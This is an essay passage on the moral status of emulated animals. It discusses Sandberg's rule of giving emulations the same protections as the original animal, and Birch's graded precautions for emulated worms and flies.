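In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes a rule that doesn't require estimating a probability. Because the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain, he suggests assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treating it accordingly. Under this rule, if a procedure would require pain relief for a real mouse, researchers should give an emulated mouse the equivalent, perhaps by silencing its pain circuits.

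The principle would be easy for a laboratory to apply, since ethics committees already have rules for mice. It also guards against the more serious mistake, which is withholding pain relief from a program that can feel. That could cause great suffering, whereas giving pain relief to a program that can't feel wastes some effort.

One objection is that the principle needs a standard for what counts as an emulation. Eon Systems, for example, called its virtual fly an uploaded animal. Applying the principle to everything people call an emulation would protect models with little resemblance to the animal, while limiting it to perfect copies would protect nothing that exists. Any rule between these extremes needs a cut-off, even if there is no threshold at which sentience begins.

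The principle also doesn't cover simulated animals that aren't copies of real ones. A creature that evolved in a simulation and learned to guard its wounds might be a better candidate for sentience than a crude copy of a worm, but there would be no real animal to compare it with.

Assuming that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original animal might not be cautious enough, because a faulty emulation could suffer in ways the animal doesn't. For example, if a modeller left out the neurons that normally quiet an injury signal, a small wound might produce a signal that never stopped. A committee using the real animal as its guide could approve an experiment that was much worse for the emulation than it would be for the animal.

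### Birch's treatment of emulated worms and flies

Birch began taking artificial sentience seriously when he learned about OpenWorm and a Lego robot that behaved like a worm, according to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blogger's summary of his chapters on the subject. He told 80,000 Hours that the project caught his attention around 2014. He thought then that emulations might advance along with connectomes, so that an "OpenDrosophila" would follow once biologists had mapped the fly's connectome. Progress has been slower, which he attributes to a lack of sustained investment.

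The robot was weak evidence that anyone had copied a worm's mind, but Birch's broader conclusion doesn't depend on it. He separates sentience from intelligence, so he thinks an attempt to emulate an insect's brain might be more likely than a much more intelligent program to create sentience.

Birch puts an emulation in the same category as the animal it copies, so an emulated *C. elegans* would be an investigation priority and an emulated fruit fly would be a sentience candidate. In the interview, he says the living animal is still more likely to be sentient than the copy, but that we should take seriously the possibility that recreating the general kind of computation is enough for sentience.

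He opposes banning brain emulation, partly because emulations could replace clearly sentient animals in experiments. He thinks it would be inconsistent to allow experiments on those animals while outlawing an alternative that only might be sentient. *The edge of sentience in AI* reports his fear of a "suffering explosion" if people think they can do anything they like to the emulations.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that "knowingly risks" creating artificial sentience. Birch thinks this wording would cover almost nobody if researchers had to believe they were close to creating sentience, and much of the AI industry if carelessness was enough. For lab-grown brain tissue, Birch suggests that review boards weigh possible harms against benefits, as they do for animal research. The same approach could work for emulated flies.

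Birch combines a threshold for moral status with degrees of protection. He told 80,000 Hours that sentience admits a being to the "club" of those that matter morally, with no higher tier for more intelligent members. But precautions should be proportionate to the risk. In *Degrees of sentience?*, an earlier commentary on zebrafish larvae, Birch (2018) considered two reasonable reactions: that larvae deserve some protection if they are sentient, and that scientists should use them in place of adult fish. He argued that we can accept both only if protection comes in degrees. Similarly, an emulated fly could get some protection, but less than a real one.

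Under Birch's categories, a thousand faithful fly emulations would call for precautions and a billion rule-based sheep would not, whereas ranking them by expected numbers would put the sheep first. Birch's result seems better, because we have some idea of what would be bad for a fly. But his categories have a cut-off too. An emulated worm would call for more research, not immediate precautions, even if someone ran a billion copies of it. The number of copies can make precautions more urgent only if the evidence about that kind of animal already makes it a candidate.
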